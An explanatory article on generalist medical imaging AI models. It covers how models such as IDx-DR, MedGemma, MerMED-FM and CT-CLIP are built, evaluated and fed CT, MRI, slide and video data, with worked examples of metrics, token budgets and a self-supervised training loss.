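# Generalist medical imaging models: how they work, how they compare and where they remain untested

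## What a generalist medical imaging model is and why it was proposed

A generalist medical imaging model is an AI system that handles several modalities and several tasks in one architecture. A modality is a kind of medical image, such as an X-ray, CT, MRI, ultrasound, tissue slide, or photograph of the skin or the back of the eye. A task is a clinical job, such as classifying an image, outlining a lesion, writing a report or answering a question. The idea took its present form in 2023 as an alternative to specialist models, which are built for a single modality, specialty or task.

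A patient with diabetes needs regular photographs of the retina because the disease damages its small blood vessels. Diabetes also harms the kidneys, so a doctor may order an ultrasound, and a bad cough may later lead to a chest X-ray. With specialist models, each of these images goes to a different product. *Multimodal, Multi-Disease Medical Imaging Foundation Model (MerMED-FM)* (Zhou, Quek and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar case, a patient with both eye and kidney disease, to argue for a single model.

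### One product for each question

For the eye photographs, the clinic could use IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to work without a clinician also reading the image. The FDA authorised it only to detect more than mild diabetic retinopathy in adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and have not been diagnosed with retinopathy before. Regulators call this the device's intended use, meaning the exact purpose, image type and patient group for which they authorise it.

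The kidney scan needs other software, and which software depends on the question. *Automation of the kidney function prediction and classification through ultrasound-based kidney imaging* (Kuo, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that estimates how well the kidneys filter blood, which a person cannot judge by looking at the scan. Measuring the kidney's size is a separate product feature. *EPIQ Series Diagnostic Ultrasound System, Affiniti Series Diagnostic Ultrasound System*, an FDA record copied by the consultancy Innolitics, describes one that places measuring callipers on the kidney and spleen and lets the user move them. The chest X-ray needs a third system, which would typically detect pneumonia but not write the rest of the radiologist's report.

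A specialist model can also miss signs of other diseases in the images it reads. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR, which was built to detect diabetic retinopathy, in ten primary care offices. Among the 819 patients whose results could be fully analysed, human graders recorded an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11. IDx-DR worked as designed and classified six of those 11 as not needing referral. The researchers estimate that about two of the six would have some form of glaucoma. They stress that they did not design the trial to measure this, and two patients in 819 is a small number.

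The narrowness comes from how developers build these models. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) describe one example in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*. They gathered 128,175 retinal photographs from the United States and India and paid 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees to grade them, with three to seven grades for each photograph. The graders averaged 9,774 images each, or more than half a million gradings in total. The model was a neural network, a mathematical function with about 22 million adjustable numbers. For each photograph, the training software compared the network's grade with the doctors' grade and adjusted the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the whole collection, the network could compute four probabilities from a photograph's pixels: that the patient had moderate or worse retinopathy, that the patient had severe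 or worse retinopathy, that the central retina was swollen, and that the photograph was good enough to grade.

The network had no output for anything else. Gulshan and colleagues warned that it might miss lesions it was not trained to find and could not replace a full eye examination. For the next such model, they recommended a large new collection of images with tens of thousands of abnormal cases, so covering each additional disease meant finding more images and paying graders again.

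The number of products still grew. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 FDA authorisations of AI-enabled devices up to June 2026, with the annual number rising from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. Counting new versions of the same product once leaves 1,195 distinct devices. About 76% fall under radiology. The regulatory route probably helped, since about 96% of the authorisations went through the 510(k) procedure, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A product with no such forerunner can take the De Novo route, which opens a new device category and so tends to make the next product for the same narrow purpose easier to authorise. Of 40 De Novo grants, 22 opened categories that later gained 181 more devices through 510(k).

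The devices also come from many suppliers. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* examined 952 devices from 372 companies and found that 228 of those companies had just one product. A hospital that wanted broad coverage would have to deal with many vendors.

### How to score a model with one job

A product with one intended use is at least simple to test. In the IDx-DR trial, Abràmoff and colleagues compared the software's result for each patient with a grade from a specialist reading centre, which used separate, more detailed images of the patient's eyes.

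| Reading centre's verdict | Flagged by IDx-DR | Cleared by IDx-DR | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| None, or mild only | 65 | 556 | 621 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases the model flags, here 173 of 198, or 87.4%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases it does not flag, here 556 of 621, or 89.5%.

The chance that a flagged patient has the disease depends on prevalence, the share of patients in a given setting who have it, as well as on sensitivity and specificity. Prevalence in the trial was about 24%, partly because the investigators had recruited extra patients at higher risk; without them it was 19% (97 of 500). Of the 238 people the software flagged, 173 had the disease, or about 73%. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same in a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease, the software would correctly flag about 44 of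 the 50 ill patients in every 1,000 and wrongly flag about 100 of the other 950. Fewer than one in three flagged patients would have the disease.

Most models produce a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a case counts as positive. Suppose three diseased patients score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four healthy ones score 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. A cut-off of 0.55 catches two of the three diseased patients and clears three of the four healthy ones. Lowering it to 0.3 catches all three diseased patients but clears only two healthy ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a single cut-off. It is the chance that the model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. These seven patients make 12 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient, and the diseased patient scores higher in nine, so the AUROC is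 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Gulshan and colleagues' model had an AUROC of 0.991 on photographs from an American screening network. Its sensitivity was 90.3% and its specificity 98.1% at one cut-off, and 97.5% and 93.4% at another. A screening programme and a busy eye clinic might reasonably choose different cut-offs, and the AUROC does not indicate which one either should use.

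The source of the test images also matters. Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, call a test out-of-distribution when the developers used no data from its source at any stage of building the model. The test that gave an AUROC of 0.991 does not qualify, because the screening network behind it also supplied some of the development images, although no photograph appeared in both sets. The team's other test set, from three French hospitals, does qualify, and the AUROC there was almost the same, at 0.990.

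None of these numbers measures whether doctors make better decisions with the software. Researchers test this with a reader study, in which clinicians judge a model's output or work through cases with and without it.

### Foundation models and the words around them

Around 2020, AI researchers outside medicine found that one large model with broad enough training could do many tasks. A Stanford research centre coined the name "foundation model" in August 2021, according to *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Developers first give a foundation model broad training, called pretraining, and then adapt it to particular uses. They often do this by fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on data for one task. Sometimes a prompt alone is enough, and the model is then said to perform the task zero-shot, meaning without fine-tuning for it.

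Pretraining usually needs no expert labels because the training task comes from the data itself. The software can hide part of a text and train the model to fill it in, or train the model to match an X-ray with the radiologist's report on it. Reusing a pretrained model was not wholly new, since Gulshan and colleagues had started their retinal network from one trained on photographs of everyday objects. But pretraining became broader and could replace more of the later work.

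An encoder is the part of a network that turns an image into a list of numbers for the rest of the system to use. A token is one unit of input to a language model, typically a word or a piece of one. Developers convert an image into a fixed number of tokens so that a language model can process it alongside text. A vision-language model joins an encoder to a language model in this way, and it takes images and text as input and answers in text.

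A generalist model in the medical sense is a medical foundation model that serves several modalities and tasks. Many medical foundation models are not generalist. RETFound, for example, has broad pretraining but works only on eye images. Some papers use "generalist" differently. Mehmood, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, apply it to models trained broadly on non-medical data, and *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) applies it to GPT, Claude and DeepSeek. "General-purpose model" is a clearer name for these, and it also suits an image encoder trained on everyday photographs.

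### The 2023 proposal

The best-known case for generalist medical models is *Foundation models for generalist medical artificial intelligence* (Moor, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023), published in *Nature* in April 2023. It sets out a specification for such models and predicts that they will largely replace task-specific ones, but it does not report a system. At the time, the FDA had approved more than 500 AI models for clinical medicine, most of them for one or two narrow tasks.

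Moor and colleagues wanted users to be able to set the model a task in ordinary words, without retraining it. A doctor might ask whether a mass on a brain scan looks more like a tumour or an abscess, or how thick the gallbladder wall is on an ultrasound. If the question involves something unfamiliar, the doctor could include a few examples in the prompt, such as the histories of ten patients with a newly discovered infection. The model should also accept and produce any mixture of data types. Earlier systems that combined data types needed the same fixed set every time, such as an image, a text and a laboratory result. Breaking all the data into tokens would let the user include whatever is in the patient's record and get back text, a marked-up image or both.

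Moor and colleagues' last requirement was that models could draw on medical knowledge, through structured databases or by retrieving articles and past cases. A conventional model learns a statistical link between pixels and a label and has no information about anatomy or how a disease progresses. In their hypothetical example, a camera in the duodenum shows a large vessel where none should be. A model with anatomical knowledge might infer an abnormal connection to the aorta even if its training data contained no example of one.

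A common hope is that generalist models will need little or no labelled data for each new task, which would remove the need for the half-million gradings. How well that works depends heavily on whether a model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Moor and colleagues suggested that a hospital could adapt a model to a new X-ray scanner this way, but they noted that researchers had so far seen the ability mainly in large language models, so extending it to images was an extrapolation. They also said that no existing model had all three capabilities, and that the language models of the day did not reliably produce factual statements. More than two years later, *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging* (2025) still placed the fully autonomous medical generalist "on the horizon" and said the tools now arriving were assistants.

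According to the article, generalist models are harder to test than single-purpose ones. Developers of a model that diagnoses one cancer from brain scans need to check only that use. If users can ask for any diagnosis from a brain scan, nobody can list in advance all the ways the model might fail. Individual answers are also harder to check. One pathologist can verify the reading of one slide, but an answer that combines a slide, a scan and a treatment recommendation may need a panel of specialists.

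### Three things that "one architecture" can mean

Systems called generalist differ in what they share between tasks, and what each one shares determines what its developers have to test.

**A shared encoder, fine-tuned anew for each task.** MerMED-FM, the model of Zhou and colleagues, works this way. After pretraining on many modalities, the team attaches a small classifier with one output per disease and trains encoder and classifier together on the data for that task. Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so the result is a family of models with a common ancestor. The diabetic patient's retina and kidneys would go through two different networks. Each network has a fixed question and a fixed set of answers, and developers can test it much as they would test a specialist model. The catch is that a good result for one member of the family is weak evidence about another. (Developers can also freeze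 the encoder and train only the small classifiers, in which case the hospital really does run one encoder for everything.)

Some generalist models use the same weights for every task, and the user's prompt sets the task. The weights are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Examples are Med-PaLM M, the Google system that *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* (2024) presented with a benchmark of 14 tasks, and Google's later MedGemma when users prompt it without fine-tuning. This design is the closest match to what Moor and colleagues described, and the hardest to test. The wording of the prompt is part of the input, and users can set tasks that no one has checked. An update meant to improve performance on chest X-rays also changes the weights used for skin photographs, so every task needs to be retested with each new version. Free-text answers need further checks beyond ordinary classification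 scores. Alfattni (2026), in *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, includes factual accuracy, omissions, uncertainty and usability among these.

**A language model that calls separate modules.** In this design, the language model interprets the request, sends the image to a suitable tool and reports the result. An early example is MedVersa, whose language model can direct separate vision modules. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* presents HetMedAgent, a framework that combines general-purpose language models with specialist models and human clinicians. It argues that the language models contribute reasoning and the specialist models contribute precision. Every module needs testing, but that is not enough, because the language model can choose the wrong module or misreport its result. If it chooses the right module in 98% of cases, and that module is correct in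 90% of them, the whole system is right in about 88% of cases, before counting any reporting errors. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) adds that overseers have to decide which tools the system may use and which actions need a person's approval. They also have to keep monitoring the system, since its performance can drift when someone replaces a tool or an underlying model.

A score for one design does not apply to another, even when both use the same underlying model. Sellergren and colleagues note that MedGemma may score lower when it classifies an image by generating text than when a dedicated classifier is trained on its encoder. A single accuracy figure for "the model" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the two methods produced it.

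A model that can read a retina, a kidney and a chest also does not necessarily consider them together, as many people would expect from the name "generalist". Zhou and colleagues say they have not yet evaluated MerMED-FM on combining different images of one patient. In radiology, "multimodal" often means combining a scan with the patient's history or blood tests, and Alfattni uses it this way. For the patient with diabetes, a model that reads each image separately would give three readings rather than a single judgement about a disease that affects the whole body.

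### What developers promise

Supporters of generalist models make three main claims for them, and each has a plausible mechanism and a known difficulty.

A network trained on many kinds of image should be able to apply what it learns in one specialty to another. It may learn features that help with a kind of image it has few examples of, and Moor and colleagues expected models to handle tasks with scarce data by drawing on related problems. Zhou and colleagues make the same claim for MerMED-FM, but they also describe problems with joint training. Features that look alike in two modalities may mean different things, learning from one modality can interfere with learning from another, and training on new images can erase what the network learned from old ones.

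Developers should need fewer labels to train a generalist model, because pretraining can use images that no expert has marked. Niu and colleagues describe labels in medical imaging as scarce, inconsistent and expensive. The test cases still need correct labels, though, and Gulshan and colleagues found that extra grades per image made a large difference in the set they used to measure performance but none in the training set. Needing fewer labels also doesn't make the images easier to get. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* describes medical data as scarce, split among institutions and bound by privacy rules.

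The last claim is that a hospital would have only one system to install, maintain and oversee. Zhou and colleagues argue that this would ease integration with hospital software and make oversight more consistent. How far this holds depends on the design. A hospital that runs a dozen fine-tuned versions of one encoder still has a dozen models to keep track of, and a modular system still has each of its modules to maintain. A single set of weights does simplify the work, but Moor and colleagues warn that any fault in a foundation model spreads to every application built on it. Having fewer systems to install also doesn't reduce the evidence needed. IDx-DR needed a trial with 900 participants to support one finding in one kind of photograph. A model that offered to read images of the retina, kidneys and lungs would need evidence for each, and more if users could ask about anything else they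 saw.

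## How scans, slides and photographs become one kind of input

A generalist model built around a language model takes every image as a sequence of tokens. A skin photograph is easy to convert because it is already a flat colour picture. A CT scan is a stack of hundreds of grey slices whose values are physical measurements, and a scanned tissue slide can hold several billion pixels. Developers have to shrink or skip much of this data before it reaches the model, and the model cannot recover the lost information.

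Google's MedGemma models are a good case to study because developers can download the weights and Google has described, almost step by step, how it prepared the images for one version, MedGemma 1.5.

### The MedGemma family

Google released the first two MedGemma models in May 2025. One had 4 billion weights and took both images and text, and the other had 27 billion and took only text. According to Google Research's *MedGemma*, a 27-billion-weight version that takes images followed in July, along with a separate image encoder, MedSigLIP. Sellergren and colleagues made MedSigLIP by fine-tuning the 400-million-weight encoder of Gemma 3, Google's general-purpose open model, on millions of medical images paired with text.

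The CT and MRI images were single slices. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) lists 59,979 CT slices and 47,622 MRI slices, alongside 32.6 million small patches cut from tissue slides. MerMED-FM also works from single slices. Training on single slices taught a model what they look like, but not how to read a scan by moving through it, as a radiologist does.

MedGemma 1.5 was meant to close that gap. Golden and Mahvar (2026) announced it on 13 January 2026 in *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*. It has 4 billion weights and adds four abilities: reading CT and MRI volumes, reading whole tissue slides, drawing boxes around anatomy on an X-ray, and comparing chest X-rays taken at different times.

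Mohta and Golden (2026) announced MedGemma 2, the current generation, on 3 December 2026 in *Introducing MedGemma 2*. It is built on Gemma 4 and comes in two sizes. The larger has 25.2 billion weights, of which 3.8 billion are active for any one token, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet*. The smaller, E4B, runs on phones and laptops.

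### From a square picture to 256 tokens

The encoder in MedGemma 1.5 accepts only flat colour images of 896 by 896 pixels. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) says that Google kept the encoder's weights unchanged from MedGemma 1 while it trained the language model further. Every new kind of input therefore had to be supplied in this image format.

MedGemma 1.5 has the same architecture as Gemma 3, and *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how that architecture processes an image. The software cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, giving a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches. The encoder computes a list of numbers for each patch. The software then averages the lists in four-by-four blocks, which leaves a 16 by 16 grid of 256 lists. A final calculation changes the length of each list to match the lists that represent words, and the resulting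 256 tokens go into the prompt alongside the text. A chest X-ray takes up 256 tokens, and a pair of X-rays from two visits takes up 512.

Each token represents an area of 56 by 56 pixels. It is a long list of numbers that can record edges and texture, but the model still averages a patch containing a small finding with fifteen neighbouring patches.

For large flat images, the bigger loss comes earlier, when the software shrinks the picture to 896 pixels. For example, a mammogram 240 mm tall with 0.07 mm pixels has about 3,400 pixels from top to bottom. After shrinking, each pixel covers about 0.27 mm, which is larger than some of the calcium specks that can point to early breast cancer. A user could crop the picture and send that part at full detail for another 256 tokens, but would have to know where to crop.

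### Three CT windows in one colour picture

CT measures how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays, in Hounsfield units. Water is 0, air is about −1,000, and dense bone can reach 1,000 or more. One colour channel of an ordinary picture has only 256 levels. If those levels cover 2,048 Hounsfield units, each level spans eight units, while grey and white matter in the brain differ by only about ten. Radiologists deal with this on screen by windowing. They pick a narrow range, show everything below it as black and everything above it as white, and switch to another range for another organ.

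Google put three windows into one picture, one in each colour channel. Red covers −1,024 to 1,024, so that outlines stay visible anywhere in the body, from lung to bone. Google used green for soft tissue, from −135 to 215, because green contributes most to brightness in standard image processing. Blue covers only 0 to 80, to show fresh bleeding and subtle differences in the brain. The table gives illustrative channel values for some typical tissues.

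| Tissue and an illustrative value | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-filled lung (−800) | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| White matter (30) | 131 | 120 | 96 |
| Grey matter (40) | 132 | 128 | 128 |
| Fresh blood (65) | 136 | 146 | 207 |
| Bone (700) | 215 | 255 | 255 |

White and grey matter are one level apart in red, eight in green and 32 in blue. A bleed shows up as a patch of strong blue. The lung registers only in red, at eight Hounsfield units per level. The model loses little detail there, because a radiologist's usual lung window is about 1,500 units wide, or roughly six units per level on a screen with 256 greys. The frozen encoder had also already been trained on some images coloured this way, since Google used the method on single slices for MedGemma 1.

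MRI has no fixed intensity scale, so the same tissue can give different numbers on two scanners. Google's software rescales each MRI volume so that its darkest point is 0 and its brightest is 255, then copies the result into all three colour channels, which makes the picture grey. But one extreme value can set the scale for everything else. If ordinary tissue in a volume runs from 0 to 1,000 and a single artefact reaches 4,000, the tissue occupies only the lowest quarter of the levels.

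### Eighty-five slices from a scan

MedGemma 1.5 takes a CT or MRI scan as a series of pictures, each showing one horizontal slice. Google capped the series at 85 slices, which comes to 21,760 tokens at 256 tokens per slice. It did this to keep the whole input, including the reason for the scan and the radiologist's findings, under 32,000 tokens so that training would fit in memory. If a study has more than 85 slices, the software picks 85 evenly spaced ones.

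In a hypothetical chest CT of 400 slices spaced 1 mm apart, keeping 85 leaves one slice about every 4.7 mm. If slices are treated as thin planes, a round nodule 4 mm across lies wholly between two kept slices in about 15% of possible positions, because its centre can fall within a 0.7 mm stretch of each 4.7 mm gap without the nodule touching either slice. Real slices have some thickness, so a nodule in the gap may leave a faint trace of its edge.

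At most one kept slice cuts through the nodule, whereas the full scan shows it on about four slices in a row. Radiologists rely on those consecutive slices to distinguish a nodule from a small blood vessel, which also looks like a round spot when cut across. They scroll to see whether the spot continues. Many guidelines for chance findings start routine follow-up at around 6 mm, so missing a 4 mm nodule will often have no consequence. In this example, a 6 mm nodule always appears on at least one kept slice, but about 72% of the time it appears on only one.

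The cap applies to the whole study, which can contain several volumes. An MRI examination usually consists of several sequences, each showing different properties of the tissue. Google's software stacks them end to end and samples the stack evenly, which favours whichever sequence has the most slices. Suppose a brain examination has one sequence of 180 thin slices and three of 30 slices spaced 5 mm apart. The software keeps 85 of the 270 slices, or roughly one in three, which leaves each of the shorter sequences with nine or ten slices about 16 mm apart. A small bleed visible on only one of those shorter sequences could easily fall between the slices that are kept.

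The encoder also processes each slice alone. Only the language model can relate neighbouring slices, and by then each one has been reduced to 256 tokens. The approach still improved results on Google's own test volumes, where MedGemma 1.5 classified conditions better than MedGemma 1, by 3 percentage points on CT and more on MRI.

Keeping every slice of the 400-slice scan would have required 102,400 tokens, nearly five times the cap. In layers where the model compares every token with every other, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the token count, so it would have risen about 22-fold.

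### A sample of patches from a tissue slide

Tissue slides are far larger than scans. Google's software first maps the tissue at low magnification so that it can ignore bare glass. It then picks one magnification at random (5×, 10× or 20×, with nearly equal chances) and cuts the tissue into non-overlapping squares of 896 by 896 pixels. If there are more than 126 squares, it keeps 126 at random. These 126 squares become 32,256 tokens, more than a CT scan gets, because the text that goes with a slide is shorter. The squares stay in their original order, which preserves some information about position, but two neighbours in the sequence may come from places far apart on the slide.

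A slide scanned at 40×, a common full magnification, might measure 100,000 by 80,000 pixels and hold nearly 10,000 squares. MedGemma 1.5's training pipeline goes up to 20×, where the same slide measures 50,000 by 40,000 pixels.

| Magnification | Whole squares on the slide | Share kept if tissue covers all of it | Share kept if tissue covers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40× (for comparison) | 9,879 | 1.3% | 2.6% |
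| 20× | 2,420 | 5.2% | 10% |
| 10× | 594 | 21% | 42% |
| 5× | 143 | 88% | 100% |

At 5× magnification, the model gets nearly all the tissue on a slide, but each pixel is about 2 micrometres wide. A cell nucleus 8 micrometres wide is then four pixels across, too few to show the details that pathologists use to grade many cancers. At 20×, the nucleus is 16 pixels across, but the model gets only a small sample of the tissue.

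A random sample of 126 squares is enough for some questions. If a tumour fills most of the tissue, nearly any such sample will contain it. But the sample can easily miss a small deposit of cancer in a lymph node. If the deposit fills ten squares at 20×, making it about 1.6 mm across, on the slide that is half covered by tissue, the chance of missing all ten is about one in three. Repeating the draw would give the model different tissue, and possibly lead to a different answer.

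A developer could work around this by running the model several times on different parts of the slide or by having a separate program choose the squares. Either fix adds a component that needs its own testing.

### Encoders that take the whole volume

Scans can instead go through an encoder that works in three dimensions from the start. Hamamci, Er and colleagues built one for chest CT, called CT-CLIP, in *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography* (*Nature Biomedical Engineering*, 2026). Despite the paper's title, CT-CLIP is not a generalist model in the medical sense, because it handles only chest CT.

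The first obstacle was that the largest public collections of 3D scans held only a few thousand cases and had no reports. The team assembled CT-RATE, which has 25,692 chest CT scans of 21,304 patients, each with the radiologist's report. Scanner software can reconstruct one scan in several ways, so the collection contains 50,188 volumes and more than 14.3 million slices. All the scans come from one centre, but the scanners came from three manufacturers and the volumes range from 100 to 600 slices. Other researchers can use CT-RATE for free, whereas the CT set that Google used to train MedGemma 1.5, which has 282,963 examples, is private.

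CT-CLIP consists of two networks, one for volumes and one for reports. One stage of the volume network relates regions within the same level of the body, and the other relates levels to one another along the scan, so a finding's shape in depth can influence the result from the start. Training adjusts both networks so that a scan and its own report produce similar lists of numbers, while a scan and another patient's report produce different ones. To check for fluid around the lungs, a user supplies one sentence stating that the finding is present and another stating that it is absent. The software calculates which sentence is closer to the scan, without anyone having to label scans for that finding beforehand.

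The team compared CT-CLIP, used zero-shot, with CT-Net, an earlier network that needs labels for each abnormality. They retrained CT-Net on CT-RATE, using a language model to extract labels for 18 abnormalities from the reports. CT-CLIP's average AUROC was 0.102 higher on held-out scans from the same centre, and 0.085 and 0.087 higher on two out-of-distribution sets. An independent clinical group ran one of the out-of-distribution tests on its own private scans without adapting the model, which makes that result more convincing. Scores rose steadily as the team increased the training data from about a tenth of CT-RATE to all of it, so the collection is probably still too small.

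This is good evidence for learning from reports but weaker evidence for processing volumes whole, because CT-Net is also a 3D network. The team's second model, CT-CHAT, allows a slightly more direct test of whole-volume processing. It joins CT-CLIP's encoder to a language model, which the team fine-tuned on 2.7 million questions and answers drawn from CT-RATE. CT-CHAT outperformed several assistants made for flat images, including LLaVA-Med and CXR-LLaVA, but those assistants also had different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the input. Three radiologists also preferred CT-CHAT's reports to those of two earlier 3D systems, but stressed that such models need substantial progress before clinical use.

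A model that takes in the whole volume still has to discard detail. Hamamci and colleagues had to resample their scans to a common spacing, and they note that 3D models need more computing power and that fewer pretrained ones are available to start from. The output of a 3D encoder is also often too long for a language model. *Resolution Meets Reduction* (2026), which compares ways of writing radiology reports from 3D scans, describes the usual remedy. The encoder produces a three-dimensional grid of lists, and a further step shrinks the grid by a chosen factor in each direction. The total compression is the product of the three factors.

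Suppose an encoder turns a scan of 350 by 350 by 400 mm into a grid of 32 by 32 by 32, or 32,768 lists of numbers. Halving each side of the grid leaves 4,096 tokens, each describing a block of about 22 by 22 by 25 mm. MedGemma 1.5 would use 21,760 tokens for the same scan. Each of its tokens also covers about 22 by 22 mm, but only within a single slice, and the 3 or 4 mm between slices is skipped. The volume encoder therefore uses fewer tokens in this example and leaves no gaps, but a 4 mm nodule could be lost in the summary of a block about 360 times its volume. Finding out whether the gaps or the coarser summaries do more harm would require comparing two models trained on the same data that differ only in how they take in the scan.

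The slice method has a large practical advantage for a generalist model because a single encoder can process skin photographs, X-rays, scans and slides, and improvements to it can benefit all of them. CT-CLIP's volume encoder is not designed for photographs, so a developer who wanted the best encoder for each modality would need several, plus a way to feed all their outputs to one language model.

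### Ultrasound, surgery and PET

The datasets that Google added for MedGemma 1.5 include no ultrasound, PET or video. The model can take a still ultrasound frame like any other picture, and one frame may be enough for measuring a kidney. But much of an ultrasound examination is about movement, such as how a heart valve closes. Five seconds of video at 30 frames per second is 150 frames, or 38,400 tokens at 256 per frame, which is over the 32,000-token limit. The frames are also harder to relate to each other than CT slices, which lie at known, equal distances, because the ultrasound operator tilts and slides the probe by hand.

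Surgical video has the same problem on a larger scale. An hour of video sampled at one frame per second yields 3,600 frames, and a bleed that starts and stops between two frames doesn't appear in any of them.

A natural response is to use fewer tokens for each frame, but *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) suggests that this can lose useful detail. This Google model uses Gemma 4's encoder for general, non-medical images and video. Its developers used 280 tokens for each still image and 140 for each video frame. When they trained with 70 per frame instead, video results improved in tests that also used 70, but results got worse in tests that used 140, and not only for video. The developers think this is probably because coarse frames discard spatial detail that would otherwise have helped the model with images in general. These findings may not carry over to ultrasound, but small details probably matter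 even more in a medical image.

PET fits badly for another reason. It measures how strongly tissue takes up a radioactive tracer, and doctors compare that measurement between visits to judge whether a treatment is working. The CT windows don't apply to PET, and the MRI method would make the measurements impossible to compare. If a tumour has an uptake of 4 and the bladder, where tracer collects, reaches 40, setting the brightest point to 255 puts the tumour at level 26. If the bladder reaches only 20 at the next visit, the unchanged tumour gets level 51 and looks twice as bright. A fixed window, like the ones for CT, would fix this. But PET usually comes with a CT of the same body, and the two volumes would have to share the 85 slices. If they shared them evenly, a scan covering a metre of the body would have one PET slice every 24 mm.

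### More room in MedGemma 2

MedGemma 2's training data include ultrasound and surgical video, according to *Google推出新一代醫療AI開放模型MedGemma 2 可查病歷、分析醫療影像 手機也能離線執行* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese daily Liberty Times (自由時報). The article also lists CT, MRI, tissue slides, retinal images and heart tracings, but not PET. It reports that Google tested both sizes of the model with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, four times the limit that shaped MedGemma 1.5.

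The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two image encoders for the new base model, one with 150 million weights in the E4B size and one with 550 million in most of the larger models. Both accept pictures of different proportions, so a tall X-ray no longer has to be made square. The number of tokens per picture is no longer fixed either. Developers can choose a budget of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120, according to Google's guide *Vision understanding*.

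If MedGemma 2 keeps these settings, the 400-slice chest CT would take 112,000 tokens at 280 tokens per slice, which fits within the tested length. At 1,120 tokens per slice, only about 115 slices would fit, but each would be in much finer detail. The hour of surgery at one frame per second would still be too long, since it needs 252,000 tokens even at the lowest setting. Even when every slice fits, how well the model reads them depends on what Google trained it to do with long series.

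Memory remains a limit. 自由時報 reports that the larger model needs about 58 GB to run at standard precision, and Google recommends a graphics processor with at least 80 GB. The E4B model needs about 18 GB, or 4 to 5 GB in compressed form, but Faisal notes that Google has not published accuracy scores for the compressed version. A long scan uses more memory than a single photograph, so a clinic that runs the model on a phone will probably have to use fewer slices or fewer tokens per slice.

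The token budget can affect accuracy. In the *EmbeddingGemma 2* tests, overall results improved steadily as the number of tokens per image rose. Two hospitals could therefore get different answers from the same version of MedGemma 2 on the same scan if one hospital's developer chose 70 tokens per slice and the other's chose 280. Anyone reporting a test result for the model would need to state the budget, the number of slices and how the software picked them.

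## How one network is trained on many imaging types

A common input format lets one network receive scans, slides and photographs, but developers still need a way to train it on all of them. Training software adjusts the network to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from a target. Developers of generalist models mostly take the target from the images themselves, from text that already accompanies them, or from another model's output, rather than from doctors' grades.

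### Learning from images alone

Zhou and colleagues trained MerMED-FM on about 3.3 million unlabelled images to give consistent results for different versions of the same image. Its encoder is fairly small, with 85.8 million weights according to the *MerMED-FM Model Card* (2026). Pretraining took about three days on eight graphics processors.

For each image, the software makes 12 altered versions, called views. Two are crops of 224 by 224 pixels and ten are crops of 96 by 96, with random changes such as blurring and shifted colours. Two networks of the same design, the student and the teacher, turn the views into lists of 256 numbers. The software measures how similar two lists are on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated.

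It then compares each view with a memory of 65,536 lists from recently processed images, in which new lists replace the oldest. The list for a chest X-ray view should be close to the stored lists from other chest X-rays and far from those from retinal images. The software converts each view's similarities into shares that add up to 1 and adjusts the student so that its shares for one view match the teacher's shares for another view of the same image.

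Zhou and colleagues describe this loss in words. Their description and settings closely match MaSSL, a method for everyday photographs for which Silva, Pedrini and Ramírez Rivera (2024), in *Learning from Memory*, give the formula:

p(k) = exp(s(k)/τS) / Σj exp(s(j)/τS)

q(k) = exp(t(k)/τT) / Σj exp(t(j)/τT)

Loss = −Σk q(k) · log p(k)

Here s(k) is the similarity between the student's list for one view and stored item k, and t(k) is the similarity between the teacher's list for another view and the same item. The temperatures τS and τT control how much of the total share goes to the closest items. MerMED-FM uses 0.1 for the student and a lower temperature for the teacher, starting at 0.04, which makes the teacher's shares more concentrated.

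Suppose the memory holds only three items, and the new image is a chest X-ray with fluid around one lung. The table gives each item's similarity to the new image, followed by the resulting share.

| Stored item | Teacher | Student before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray with fluid | 0.80 → 0.73 | 0.60 → 0.27 | 0.80 → 0.73 |
| Clear X-ray | 0.76 → 0.27 | 0.70 → 0.72 | 0.70 → 0.27 |
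| Retinal photograph | 0.20 → 0.00 | 0.30 → 0.01 | 0.20 → 0.00 |
| Loss | | 1.06 | 0.58 |

At first the student's view is closer to the clear X-ray, perhaps because the crop caught little of the fluid. Training moves it towards the other X-ray with fluid, without anyone having labelled either X-ray, and the loss falls to about the lowest value possible with these teacher shares.

The loss directly updates only the student. After each step, the software moves the teacher's weights a small part of the way towards the student's. The teacher is therefore a running average of the student's recent weights, which makes it a steadier target.

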